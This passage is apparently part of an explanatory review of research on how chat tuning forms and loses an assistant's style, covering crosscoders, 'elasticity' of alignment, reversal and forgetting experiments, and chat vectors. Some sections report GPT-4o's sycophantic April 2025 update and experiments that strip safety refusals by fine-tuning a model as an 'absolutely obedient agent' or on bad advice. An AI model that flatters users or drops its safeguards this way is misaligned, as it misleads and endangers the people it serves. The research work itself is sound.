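plus a constant for each model. Each *f* is the strength of one feature, which is zero for most features on any given token. The strengths are the same in both sums, but every feature has one direction in the base model (*b*) and another in the chat model (*c*). If *b* is close to zero while *c* isn't, the feature appears to belong to the chat model alone.

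The original training method for crosscoders wrongly labelled many features as chat-only. It penalised long directions, so it could shrink *b* to zero for a feature that the base model also used, but more weakly. It could also describe the same information with different features in the two models. Minder and colleagues checked for both errors by measuring how well each chat-only direction explained the base model's activations, and most of the directions failed. They then used a method that keeps only the strongest features instead of penalising length, and most of the chat-only features it found passed the test.

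Many of these features have an obvious use for an assistant. Some respond to different kinds of harmful request. Others respond to false statements by the user, requests to rewrite a text, or the requested length of an answer. One was more than three times as active for "When were you scared?" as for "When are people scared?"

To measure how much these features matter, the researchers added them to the base model's activations, passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and calculated the KL divergence between the resulting predictions and the ordinary chat model's. Near the start of a response, the more chat-specific half of 3,176 candidate features reduced the divergence by 50 per cent, while the other half reduced it by 6 per cent. The whole dictionary reduced it by 78 per cent near the start but only 59 per cent over full responses, so the dictionary misses much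 of what the chat model does later in a response.

Two fifths of the chat-only features were active mainly on the chat template's markers. When the researchers used the chat model's activations only at those markers and the base model's activations everywhere else, the result came about as close to the chat model as it did with the more chat-specific half of the features. Much of the assistant's behaviour in this model therefore depends on what the network computes at a few fixed tokens that appear in every conversation. A change at those tokens could affect all kinds of request without showing up in ordinary web text. But the later layers in this test always came from the chat model, so the test doesn't measure the tuning they contain.

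It is harder to tell whether tuning created these features. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell a new feature from an old one that tuning has caused to respond to different text. The feature for questions about the model's feelings could be new or could come from an older feature for questions about personal experience. Failing to find a direction also doesn't prove it is absent. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) describes cases in which the standard method couldn't extract a trait's direction from a model, but a vector from a related fine-tuned version recovered it.

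These findings also may not hold for larger models. Gemma 2 2B is tiny by current standards, and the models in the work on the Assistant Axis, which had 27 to 70 billion parameters, were neither leading commercial systems nor trained to reason at length. The vectors that Sinii and colleagues trained transferred to other models of the same family, and the Assistant Axis looked similar in three families. But larger models might represent an assistant in more complicated ways, with more features that tuning created or with traits that no single direction captures.

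## Experiments that try to train the style away

If a thousand examples can change how a model writes, even fewer might change it back. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that late training is generally easy to undo. The paper won a best paper award at the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Their experiments measured the mood of film reviews and the safety of answers, so they are only indirect evidence about chat style. Later researchers also found that tuned behaviour can reverse quickly, but that the reversed models kept traces of their earlier tuning.

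### Elasticity and "resistance"

Ji and colleagues call a model elastic if a small dataset can undo what a larger one taught it. Suppose developers tune a base model *p*₀ on a dataset and get a new model *p*₁. The model is elastic if some simple procedure, using a much smaller dataset, turns *p*₁ into a model *p*₀′ that behaves almost like the original:

ρ(*p*₀′, *p*₀) ≤ ε.

Here ρ is a chosen measure of the difference in behaviour and ε is a fixed tolerance. If ρ compares how often two models write positive reviews, *p*₀′ only has to match the base model in that frequency. Its weights can be quite different, and so can any behaviour that ρ doesn't measure.

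The paper uses "resistance" to mean that the behaviour learned in pretraining resists change. The term could be misread as meaning that the chat style resists removal, but it implies nearly the opposite. Ji and colleagues use "rebound" for a tuned model's quick return towards its pretraining behaviour when further training pushes against the tuning. They claim that the more thoroughly the model was tuned, the faster it returns.

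### The compression theorem

The theory behind elasticity treats a language model as a compression program. The compressed length of a text divided by its original length measures how well the model fits it, and lower is better. Ji and colleagues consider a single model that compresses three datasets together: the pretraining text, the tuning data and a small amount of further training data. Their theorem describes what happens to the fit as the further data grow:

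dγ_tune/d*l* = Θ(−*k* × dγ_pre/d*l*).

Each γ is a compression rate, adjusted so that datasets are comparable. The ratio *k* is the size of the pretraining set divided by the size of the tuning set, *l* is the amount of further data relative to the tuning set, and Θ means "equal up to a constant factor". In words, the change in fit on each dataset is inversely proportional to its size. The model gets slightly better at predicting the pretraining text and worse at predicting the tuning data, and the second change is about *k* times as large. For LIMA, *k* is nearly 1.9 million.

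Ji and colleagues compare the pretraining and tuning datasets to a stiff spring and a soft spring joined end to end. The same force pulls on both, and the soft spring stretches more. Unlike a stretched spring, which returns by itself when released, a tuned model stays as it is until someone trains it further.

The theorem appears in several versions, which give different directions for the changes in compression rate. The rates for the two datasets move in opposite directions in the main statement, but in the same direction in one proof. The version on Peking University's project page makes the opposite directions easier to understand because it includes the assumption that the further data resemble part of the pretraining text. Training on more of that text then helps the model predict the pretraining set.

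In a simplified example, the pretraining text contains a million encyclopaedia articles, a million helpful answers and a million product listings, and the model gives each kind a probability equal to its share of all the data. Tuning adds 1,000 helpful answers, and further training adds ten listings. The ten listings increase the code length of a helpful answer by about 5 millionths of a bit and reduce the average code length of a pretraining document by less than 2 billionths of a bit. The increase is about 3,000 times as large as the reduction, as the theorem predicts, because the pretraining set is 3,000 times as large as the tuning set.

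Both changes are far too small to notice, though, and so is the effect of the tuning. The thousand helpful answers raised the share of such answers only from 33.33 to 33.36 per cent. Joint compression is the same vote-counting explanation that failed for LIMA. Because it predicts that tuning has almost no effect, it can't explain how the observed effect disappears.

Real training happens in stages, so the loss during further training doesn't include the pretraining text or the earlier tuning data. The size of the pretraining set can matter only through the weights it produced, and the theorem doesn't describe how those weights respond to further training. The theorem also assumes that the probabilities of texts follow a Pareto distribution, which is heavy-tailed, an assumption that Ji and colleagues name as the theory's main limitation. The case for elasticity therefore rests mostly on the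 experiments.

### Training between checkpoints

To test for resistance, Ji and colleagues compared how easily they could train a model back toward an earlier stage of its tuning and forward toward a later one. They tuned three Llama base models on each of three datasets, Alpaca (general instructions), TruthfulQA (factual questions) and BeaverTails (safe answers). They split each dataset into thirds and saved a checkpoint after training on each third. Each checkpoint then answered a set of new prompts. They trained later checkpoints on the answers of earlier ones, and earlier checkpoints on the answers of later ones.

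All 27 comparisons gave a lower training loss in the backward direction. These four include the largest gap and the smallest.

| Base model and data | Checkpoints | Loss, later model on earlier answers | Loss, earlier model on later answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, Alpaca | 2 and 3 | 0.2268 | 0.3229 |
| Llama 2 7B, Alpaca | 1 and 2 | 0.1589 | 0.2018 |
| Llama 3 8B, Alpaca | 1 and 2 | 0.2540 | 0.2573 |
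| Llama 2 7B, TruthfulQA | 2 and 3 | 0.1719 | 0.1721 |

Ten of the 27 gaps are smaller than 0.01, but the agreement in direction is still unlikely to be chance. The 27 comparisons aren't independent, because they come from nine tuning runs. But if each run were equally likely to go either way, the chance of all nine going in a direction chosen beforehand would be only 1 in 512.

The harder problem is what the loss measures. The average loss of a model *Q* on text from a source *P* is

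loss = H(*P*) + KL(*P* ‖ *Q*),

where H(*P*) is the entropy of the text, the part of its unpredictability that no model can remove. Only the KL term measures how far the model is from the source. If the earlier checkpoints write more predictable text, the backward direction will have a lower loss even when the distance is the same both ways. Base models tend to repeat themselves, and repetition is easy to predict, so this could well have happened. But tuning usually makes a model's output more predictable, which would bias the comparison the other way. Measuring the entropy of each checkpoint's answers and subtracting it would settle the matter.

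The two directions also train different models. The later checkpoint has seen more tuning data, so it may be better at predicting answers of that kind, whoever wrote them. The experiment used no pretraining text, so it is weak evidence that models tend to return to their pretrained behavior in particular.

### Positive reviews, then negative ones

The rebound experiment is more convincing. Ji and colleagues tuned Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive IMDb film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. They gave each model the first few tokens of a review to continue and used a separate classifier to check whether the result was positive. They did the same with safe and unsafe answers, using a scoring model to rate safety.

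The models that had seen more positive data started with higher scores, fell faster during the negative training, and ended with lower scores than models that had seen less. In each case the scores fell rapidly at first, then much more slowly. The blogger finisky notes in a summary, *ACL 2025 Best Paper*, that the curves flatten near the score of the original pretrained model. Ji and colleagues interpret the rapid fall as rebound and the flattening as resistance, since a model already close to its pretraining behaviour has no further to return.

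A higher starting score could explain a faster fall. Suppose every hundred negative reviews close a fifth of the gap between a model's score and 20 per cent. After the first hundred, a model that starts at 90 per cent loses 14 points, while one that starts at 70 loses 10. But the first model would still be ahead, with 76 per cent against 60, and under this rule it would never fall behind. The reversal in rank means that the models differed in something besides their starting scores.

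It also conflicts with the simple Bayesian account of tuning. If each positive review adds evidence that the writer likes films, a model trained on 10,000 such reviews should need more contrary evidence to change its prediction than a model trained on 1,000, not less. Recent examples evidently count for more in this kind of training than they would under Bayes' rule.

One possible reason for the change in rank is that positive and negative reviews have much in common. A model tuned on 10,000 positive reviews has already learned how IMDb reviewers discuss plots and actors, so it has little left to learn from the negative reviews except the negative opinion. A model tuned on 1,000 has to learn more of the genre at the same time. If so, the model is moving towards the new data rather than back towards pretraining. Negative reviews aren't a sample of pretraining text, and the experiment can't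 fully distinguish between these two kinds of change. The flattening near the pretrained score supports Ji and colleagues' interpretation, because the score of a model that only imitated the negative reviews should have kept falling past that point. However, learning curves often flatten for other reasons.

Ji and colleagues found rebound regardless of the order or the training method. It also appeared when they tuned on negative reviews first and positive ones afterwards, and when they used DPO for the reversal, with the negative review as the preferred answer in each pair. They found it in a 72-billion-parameter model as well.

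### Model size and pretraining volume

If elasticity comes from pretraining, models with more pretraining should be more elastic. Ji and colleagues compared copies of TinyLlama, a small open model, saved after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. With more pretraining, the score fell faster at first and more slowly afterwards. Copies saved at 0.1, 0.5 and 1 trillion tokens showed the same trend on the film reviews. Larger models also showed it in a comparison of Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters.

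These trends do not follow from the theorem, which fixes only the ratio between two changes. In the example with the listings, doubling the pretraining text would double that ratio, but it would also halve the damage on the tuning data and quarter the gain on the pretraining data. The proof by Ji and colleagues works similarly. For large *k*, the rate of change on the tuning data is roughly proportional to 1/*k*, which, taken literally, implies that more pretraining would slow the fall.

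Other explanations fit the trends at least as well. Larger models often learn more from the same number of examples, and this would apply to negative reviews too. More pretraining may also make a model fragile under any later training. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) describes fine-tuning on school maths problems, using copies of the base model OLMo saved at different points in pretraining. Longer pretraining could make the outcome more sensitive to small disturbances during fine-tuning. One speculation in the paper is that models may overfit to their pretraining text and become brittle. A brittle model would lose its tuned behaviour quickly even if nothing pulled it back towards its old behaviour.

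### A rebound that needs no memory of pretraining

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, found the same quick reversals but explain them differently. They tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 8B to show a trait, then trained them on data with the opposite trait. The models quickly returned to their starting scores, however long the first stage had lasted. Undesirable late training was as easy to reverse as the desirable kind. When the researchers made models malicious by training them on bad advice, a few steps of training on good advice removed most of the malice.

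Their explanation starts from the ordinary loss. Each training step raises the score of the correct token and lowers the scores of all tokens in proportion to the probability the model currently gives them. The second part pushes down whatever the model is already inclined to write. Let *s* be the share of the model's answers that show a trait. In the simplest case, where an answer is one token and training on one answer doesn't affect the scores of others, the change in *s* at each step is proportional to

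*s*(1 − *s*) × (rebound + drive), with rebound = −*s* × *A* + (1 − *s*) × *B*.

The drive comes from the new training data. *A* is the probability that two random answers with the trait are identical, and *B* is the same probability for answers without it. If nine answers in ten are refusals and *B* is 0.1, the rebound is −0.89 when every refusal uses the same sentence (*A* = 1), but only −0.08 when the model chooses equally among ten different refusals (*A* = 0.1). A behaviour that always takes the same form should therefore be easier to reverse.

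Huang and colleagues built four sets of safety examples, ranging from a single fixed refusal to refusals rewritten in ten styles. Models trained on the narrower sets lost the refusal behaviour faster in later training, although all the models had started with equal scores. This happened even when the later training used general instructions unrelated to safety. The variety of the first dataset therefore seems to affect how long its effects last, independently of its size. LIMA is hard to place on this scale of variety because its responses cover many topics in a single style.

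The formula doesn't refer to the pretraining data, so it describes sequential training better than joint compression does, but it doesn't explain where the model ends up. In the simple case, the rebound vanishes when *s* × *A* equals (1 − *s*) × *B*, and that point need not match the base model's score. The full theory adds a term for how much training on one text changes predictions about another, which pretraining would influence. Huang and colleagues say they can't measure these forces in a large model, and they describe their results as consistent with the theory, not as a direct test of it.

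*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), another follow-up, takes elasticity as given and extends the idea to individual training examples. It proposes that models revert most when trained on examples whose answers differ greatly from what the tuned model would have predicted. The paper applies the theory by Ji and colleagues more than it independently tests it.

### Traces after a reversal

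Some effects of tuning can remain after a model's score returns to its starting level. Huang and colleagues measured how well Gemma 2 2B models predicted the data from the first stage after their scores had returned to that level. The figures are average log-probabilities per token from one of three training runs, and values closer to zero mean better predictions.

| First-stage data | Original model | 128 first-stage steps, then reversal | 1,024 first-stage steps, then reversal |
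|---|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews | −3.000 | −2.893 | −2.874 |
| Negative reviews | −3.038 | −2.921 | −2.903 |
| Safe answers | −1.376 | −1.152 | −1.041 |
| Bad advice | −2.318 | −2.080 | −2.131 |

None of the reversed models returned to the original value. Some of that difference probably comes from the reversal itself, because training on negative reviews also helps a model predict positive ones, and the original model in the table had neither stage of training. Comparing 128 with 1,024 steps gives better evidence, because both groups went through a reversal. The gap between them is small for reviews but appears in all three runs, and it is larger for safe answers. The figures for bad advice are noisier.

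The reversed models also relearned the first behaviour faster, and the longer they had originally been trained on it, the faster they relearned it. This was true of writing positive reviews, writing negative reviews, giving safe answers and being malicious. Huang and colleagues say that a simple pull towards pretraining can't explain this, because models with the same score but different training histories would then behave alike.

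An experiment with an artificial language suggests how a model can stop showing a behaviour but keep the underlying ability. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) pretrained small networks on a grammar in which each symbol could expand in several interchangeable ways. They then fine-tuned the networks on text that used only half of those expansions. Soon the networks almost never wrote the other half. But when one of the missing expansions appeared in a prompt, a network's internal state was still nearly the same as it was for the equivalent expansion in the fine-tuning text, and the network could still use the missing expansion to predict what came next. That ability began to fade only after orders of magnitude more training.

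The two kinds of forgetting also respond differently to the learning rate, η. Suppressing the output took a number of steps proportional to 1/η, while eroding the internal representations took a number proportional to 1/η². Cutting the learning rate to a tenth therefore means suppression takes ten times as many steps and erosion takes a hundred times as many. Luo and colleagues attribute the slow erosion to random drift in the weights, which accumulates as training continues. They found a similar separation between suppression and erosion in a network pretrained on text in two languages and fine-tuned on one.

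If chat tuning works the same way, a short run like LIMA's would leave the base model's other ways of writing almost intact, so they could return quickly. The assistant's manner could also return quickly after brief training to remove it. The artificial grammar is a favourable case for such recovery, though, because the fine-tuning removed options without teaching anything new.

### A chat model that writes like a base model again

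None of these reversals removed the chat style. A model trained on unsafe answers still answers users' questions. Huang and colleagues also first tuned their base models on Alpaca to follow instructions, so their "baseline" was already a basic assistant.

In August 2025, the researcher Jack Morris made a more direct attempt, using a small adapter to make OpenAI's chat model gpt-oss-20b continue ordinary text as a base model does (VentureBeat, 2025). Morris said he had recovered the base model's output distribution with some error, but he did not claim to have recovered its weights. Checking his claim would require the original base model, which OpenAI had not released.

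The adapter's small size suggests that the model still had most of its ability to write ordinary text, but it does not show that the original distribution came back. In the mixture picture, sources such as news reports, forum threads and advertisements could all have survived but in different proportions from before. Each would still sound right, so a reader of a few samples couldn't tell the difference.

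The altered model also kept some of its assistant training. Given a prompt laid out as a dialogue, it sometimes replied like a polite chatbot, but this is weak evidence because recent base models often do the same. It could also still work through reasoning tasks in OpenAI's chat template, though less well than before. An unaltered base model would be much less likely to do this. VentureBeat reported that Morris planned to try the method on Qwen's instruction-tuned models. Qwen's developers have released many of their base models too, so researchers could measure the KL divergence between a restored model and the original base model.

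## What remains of the style after training on something else

The reversal experiments trained models on text that opposed what they had learned. Most later training has another aim, such as teaching a chat model recent news or a programming language, and any effect on its style is accidental. "The chat style persists" could mean that the style survives such training, that it survives an instruction to drop it, or that it returns quickly after it seems lost, and the evidence is different for each.

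Few researchers measure style directly in these experiments, but many report scores on IFEval, the test of format rules described earlier. These scores are a rough guide to style, because a model that has gone back to continuing text like a base model will do badly, but so will a polite assistant that answers too briefly.

### A billion tokens of news

*Balancing Continuous Pre-Training and Instruction Fine-Tuning* (Jindal, Badrinath and colleagues, 2024) further pretrained both Llama 3 8B Instruct, a chat model from Meta, and its base model on recent news articles. The table gives the percentage of IFEval rules that each model followed, under lenient scoring.

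| News text added | Chat model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.4 | 19.1 |
| 100 million tokens | 45.7 | 17.8 |
| 500 million tokens | 45.3 | 19.3 |
| 1 billion tokens | 41.0 | 20.1 |

The researchers call this catastrophic forgetting and advise developers to avoid it. But training on a billion tokens, more than a thousand times the size of LIMA's dataset, removed only about a third of the chat model's lead over its base. It removed about half under the strictest scoring, which requires a model to follow every rule in a request exactly.

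The score was still falling when training ended, so more news text might have removed what remained of the style. Meta had also tuned this model on about 10 million human-annotated examples, and a style learned from only a thousand examples might disappear sooner.

The further training harmed the chat model's formatting more than its knowledge. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, rose slightly. Its score on school maths problems fell from 75.1 to 68.0 per cent, and it fell further, from 75.0 to 55.4 per cent, under stricter scoring that also depends on how the model sets out its answer.

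### Short answers in the chat template

In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) found that a much smaller dataset did much more damage. They trained three small chat models on 9,600 questions and answers about either engineering or biomedical research, formatted with the chat template. The answers averaged about 30 tokens, or roughly 290,000 tokens in all, less than half of LIMA's dataset. Training took 300 steps, about as many as LIMA's.

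IFEval scores fell by 44.9 points on average, and the median reply to an IFEval request shrank from 190 words to 20. When asked for a letter in lower case urging a friend to vote, one model wrote 155 words before the training, and after it wrote "Please go and vote in the upcoming election." That sentence still answers the request, so the model had replaced one way of answering with another rather than gone back to behaving like a base model.

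Success fell by at least 55 points on rules about structure or specific content, such as a required opening, but by only 11 on rules about length, so length rules alone don't explain the low scores. MMLU scores barely changed. Shi and colleagues calculated them from the probabilities of the answer options, without asking for a written reply.

So a chat style can disappear after about as little training as it takes to add one, if the new examples have a different style. News articles differ from chat even more, but training on them didn't teach the model to write in their style after the label for the assistant's turn.

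### Distance from the starting model

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) looked for a general rule about how much a model forgets. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen chat model on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools, with either supervised training or reinforcement learning, and then tested each resulting model on six unrelated benchmarks, including IFEval. Both methods reached similar accuracy on the new task, but supervised training lowered the benchmark scores substantially, while reinforcement learning hardly changed them.

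The best predictor of forgetting was

average KL(*p*₀ ‖ *p*) over requests from the new task,

where *p*₀ is the model before the new training and *p* is the model afterwards. A curve based on this quantity explained 71 per cent of the variation in forgetting among the language models. The size of the change to the weights was not a consistent predictor.

This correlation could have another cause, so the researchers also tested a small image network trained to classify handwritten digits as odd or even. For a picture of a 4, the label of any even digit counted as correct. Many sets of labels were therefore equally accurate, and the researchers could calculate which set was closest to the network's existing predictions. Supervised training on that set caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. The outputs the network learned evidently mattered more than the training method.

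This helps explain why reinforcement learning, which uses the model's own answers, can leave a chat style unchanged. The reward doesn't discourage the style unless the style affects the result. *Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a similar outcome for self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own outputs. The model's IFEval score was 82.5 per cent before training and 83.75, 83.25 and 80.5 per cent after training on each of three tasks.

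The rule is less useful as a remedy. Shi and colleagues added a penalty for KL divergence from the original model on the new factual answers, and the IFEval score still fell by 43.3 points. The penalty was light and may have left much of the divergence in place, so the result doesn't refute the rule.

### Stories about AI before reasoning training

Developers sometimes add a stage called midtraining between pretraining and post-training. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tests whether the effects of such a stage last. The researchers started with three copies of a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. They trained one copy on 230,000 documents, about 340 million tokens, in which fictional AI systems behave well, and another on as many documents in which the systems behave badly. The third copy skipped the stage. All three then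 had the same reasoning training, which included supervised tuning and reinforcement learning but no safety training.

On multiple-choice questions resembling the documents, the copies still differed in the expected order. In more realistic conversations, documents about good behaviour and documents about misbehaviour led to similar results on all but two tests, and on one of those the copy trained on misbehaviour documents behaved better. When the copies acted as agents, their average scores didn't differ significantly.

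OpenAI presents these results as preliminary. The effect may have faded during reasoning training, or it may never have extended far beyond the documents. A story about an AI system also differs as a training example from an answer written in the assistant's turn, so the results are weak evidence about chat style.

Later training can also change a model's behaviour more than its representations. Moskvoretskii and colleagues report that in Olmo 3, the final stage of reinforcement learning only slightly weakened the effect of steering with trait vectors taken from pretraining.

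### Instructions to drop a habit

A prompt can override much of the chat style. Chat models can play pirates and ghosts on request, and when they do, their activations move away from the assistant's end of the Assistant Axis. Habits that training has reinforced heavily may be harder to drop. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) tests whether models can follow instructions that go against the conventions they learned in training, and claims to be the first benchmark to focus on this.

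OpenAI has described two cases in which it used instructions to curb an unwanted habit in its products. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the release finished on Friday 25 April. Late on Sunday the company changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly, but it evidently didn't consider this a sufficient fix, because on Monday it began to restore the previous version.

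The case is weak evidence about whether a style survives further training. The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI thinks that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI also describes post-training as starting from a pretrained base model, so the update may have been a fresh run with a different mix of rewards rather than extra training on top of the old assistant. The company fixed the problem by bringing back an earlier model, which left open whether more training would have removed the flattery.

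It is better evidence that a company can miss a change in its model's manner. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good and users in a small trial liked the new model, although some expert testers had said its behaviour felt slightly off.

The other case is the goblin habit mentioned earlier. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the "Nerdy" personality, where the habit began, accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of goblins. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy prompt as with it. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026. GPT-5.5, which never had the Nerdy personality, mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4 did.

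A habit can persist without surviving in a network's weights, because text written by one model can pass it on to the next. OpenAI had begun training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause of its models' habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins, and the supervised training data contained many examples with these creatures. OpenAI added an instruction against mentioning them to Codex, its programming tool. It also published a command that removes the instruction for anyone who wants the creatures back, which implies that the model still has the habit.

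### Lost abilities that return

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), Zheng, Cai and colleagues argue that a model can seem to have lost an ability when it has only stopped using it. They began with Llama 2 7B Chat, which scored 100 per cent on a test of safe responses to harmful requests. Training it on ten examples that gave it the identity of an absolutely obedient agent lowered the score to zero. They then trained it on ten refusals that the original model had written, and the score rose to about 99 per cent.

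This reversal is striking, but a model that had learned to refuse everything would also score well on such a test. If the chat style returns quickly, that doesn't prove any of it had survived, because base models need little data to pick up an assistant's manner the first time. It is more useful to compare how quickly a model first learns a behaviour with how quickly it relearns it. Some of the reversal experiments described earlier made this comparison, and models relearned a behaviour faster if they had originally trained on it for longer.

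Zheng and colleagues avoided this problem by using invented facts. They pretrained a network on the biographies of 100,000 fictitious people, tuned it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on facts about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps of that last stage, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100 per cent to about 10. They then retrained copies of the network on half of the old questions and tested them on the other half. Even copies saved at the end of the training on new people got 96 per cent right. The retraining had not supplied those answers, so the network must have kept them. But bringing them out took half of a large dataset, which is much more than ten examples.

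A network can recover some lost facts while training only on new ones. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a network on two sets of invented biographies, then on new people whose answers overlapped with those of only one set. Recall of the other set collapsed, partly recovered as training on the new people continued, then slowly declined and did not recover again.

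They explain the collapse with a simplified network in which every fact's input contains a shared component of strength α. As the network learns new facts, the internal state *h* of each old fact moves at a rate of approximately

−α × (average error signal from the new facts).

This expression is the same for all the old facts, so it pushes them all in the same direction. The push favours the kind of answer that the new facts have, much as a constant push on the activations can change every reply, but it leaves the differences between the old facts almost intact. Because the network also rescales each internal state to a fixed length, a larger shared push leaves a smaller share for the part that identifies the individual fact. Once the network has learned the new facts individually, the push interferes with them too, and training reverses it. The lasting loss comes from changes specific to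 each old fact, which build up more slowly.

When Palit and colleagues subtracted the shared shift in a small transformer, the collapse disappeared. The short replies in Shi and colleagues' models might come from a similar shift, since MMLU scores barely changed. If so, the earlier style should be easy to restore. But these experiments on recovering abilities measured safety and facts, not tone or length.

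### Chat vectors

A developer can also restore the chat style without training. Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Chat Vector*, subtracted the weights of a base model from those of its chat version and added the difference to a third model:

θ_new = θ_further + (θ_chat − θ_base).

Each θ is a complete set of weights, and θ_further is the base model's weights after more pretraining. The part in brackets is the chat vector. The researchers pretrained the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on another 3.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese and added the vector from Meta's Llama 2 Chat. They compared the result with models they had tuned on about 80,000 Chinese requests and responses. GPT-4 scored the answers to 80 questions from 0 to 10, with its own answers counting as 10.

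| Starting model and steps | Score |
|---|---|
| Base, Chinese pretraining, chat vector | 7.03 |
| Base, Chinese pretraining, Chinese tuning | 6.13 |
| Base, Chinese pretraining, Chinese tuning, chat vector | 7.37 |
| Chat model, Chinese pretraining, Chinese tuning | 6.46 |

Adding the vector worked better than tuning on 80,000 examples. The method also worked in Korean and with models from another family, Mistral.

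The vector can change the language a model answers in as well as its style. When Huang, Li and colleagues added it to a different Chinese model, only 20.9 per cent of the replies to a set of safety questions were in Chinese, and the model often answered in English. At half strength, almost all the replies were in Chinese, but the score for answer quality fell from 7.07 to 4.61. Tuning the model in Chinese before adding the half-strength vector avoided that loss.

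Jindal and colleagues used the same subtraction in their news experiment. They trained the base model on a billion tokens of news, then added the difference between Llama 3 Instruct and its base. The resulting model scored 57.8 per cent on IFEval, higher than the original chat model. The method was less reliable in small models. Adding the difference from Qwen 2 to the 1.5-billion-parameter base model of Qwen 2.5 slightly lowered that model's IFEval score.

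The two ways of combining news and chat tuning give a useful comparison:

- base weights + news update to the base model + chat vector: 57.8 per cent
- base weights + chat vector + news update to the chat model: 41.0 per cent

If training on the news articles had changed the weights by the same amounts in both cases, the two models would be identical. They differ by almost 17 points, so the articles must have changed the chat model differently. One plausible reason is that chat tuning had made the model worse at predicting ordinary articles, and training on them corrected this by undoing some of the tuning. Adding a chat vector therefore shows that the chat style can work in a network altered by training on a billion tokens, but not that the style would have survived that training.

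### Why some training spares the style

The old style may persist because the new data often don't train the model out of it. Another possible explanation is that updates for unrelated tasks barely affect the parts of the network that produce the style. The chat template might also act as a cue that keeps the model's behaviour in conversation separate from its behaviour elsewhere.

The explanation based on the new data has the best support. A training example weakens the chat style only where it contains tokens that the style makes unlikely, such as an end marker after one sentence. Shi and colleagues compared training on the original short answers with training on versions that each model had rewritten itself. With the same questions, facts and template, scores on five general benchmarks fell by an average of 11.5 points with the rewritten answers and 28.1 with the originals. The models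 learned slightly fewer of the new facts from the rewritten answers. The explanation also fits the small losses under reinforcement learning, because there too the model trains on its own writing.

Unrelated updates can noticeably change the style. Jindal and colleagues' articles contained no rival style of answering users, yet training on them weakened instruction following, and the 17-point gap shows that it affected the chat model in a particular way. In *The Future of Facts* (2026), training chat models on factual sentences without a template strongly degraded their ability to follow instructions. The researchers instead put each sentence in the user's turn and left the assistant's turn unused. *IKnow* (2025) proposes a related remedy, presenting new text as requests and responses.

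The template acts as a cue, but an imperfect one. Like Claude Opus 4.6 in the earlier example, Llama 3.2 1B Instruct still writes something like its pretraining data when it has no template, according to *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026). But training on plain text does some harm to the chat behaviour, so the template does not keep the two kinds of writing fully apart.

Shi and colleagues' main experiment gives an idea of how much the two overlap. While the models learned the new facts, a penalty kept their predictions close to the original model's on other text, which the researchers varied.

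| Text to which the penalty applied | Change in IFEval score | Median reply length, compared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| None | −44.9 | 11% |
| The short factual answers | −43.3 | 19% |
| Text the model wrote without a template | −14.2 | 62% |
| The model's answers to general requests, in the template | −2.6 | 85% |

Text from outside the template prevented about two thirds of the loss inside it, so behaviour inside and outside the template must share much of the network. Answers inside the template prevented nearly all of the loss with the same number of response tokens. Some of that advantage may come from the subject matter, because the general requests included mathematics, code and instruction following, which the benchmarks also test.

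The source of the answers also mattered. In a version of the experiment that used the ordinary training loss instead of the penalty, IFEval scores fell by 4.0 points when the models trained on their own answers to the general requests, and by 7.4 points when they trained on the dataset's answers to the same requests. The dataset's answers were also helpful and in the right template, but they were in another assistant's style.
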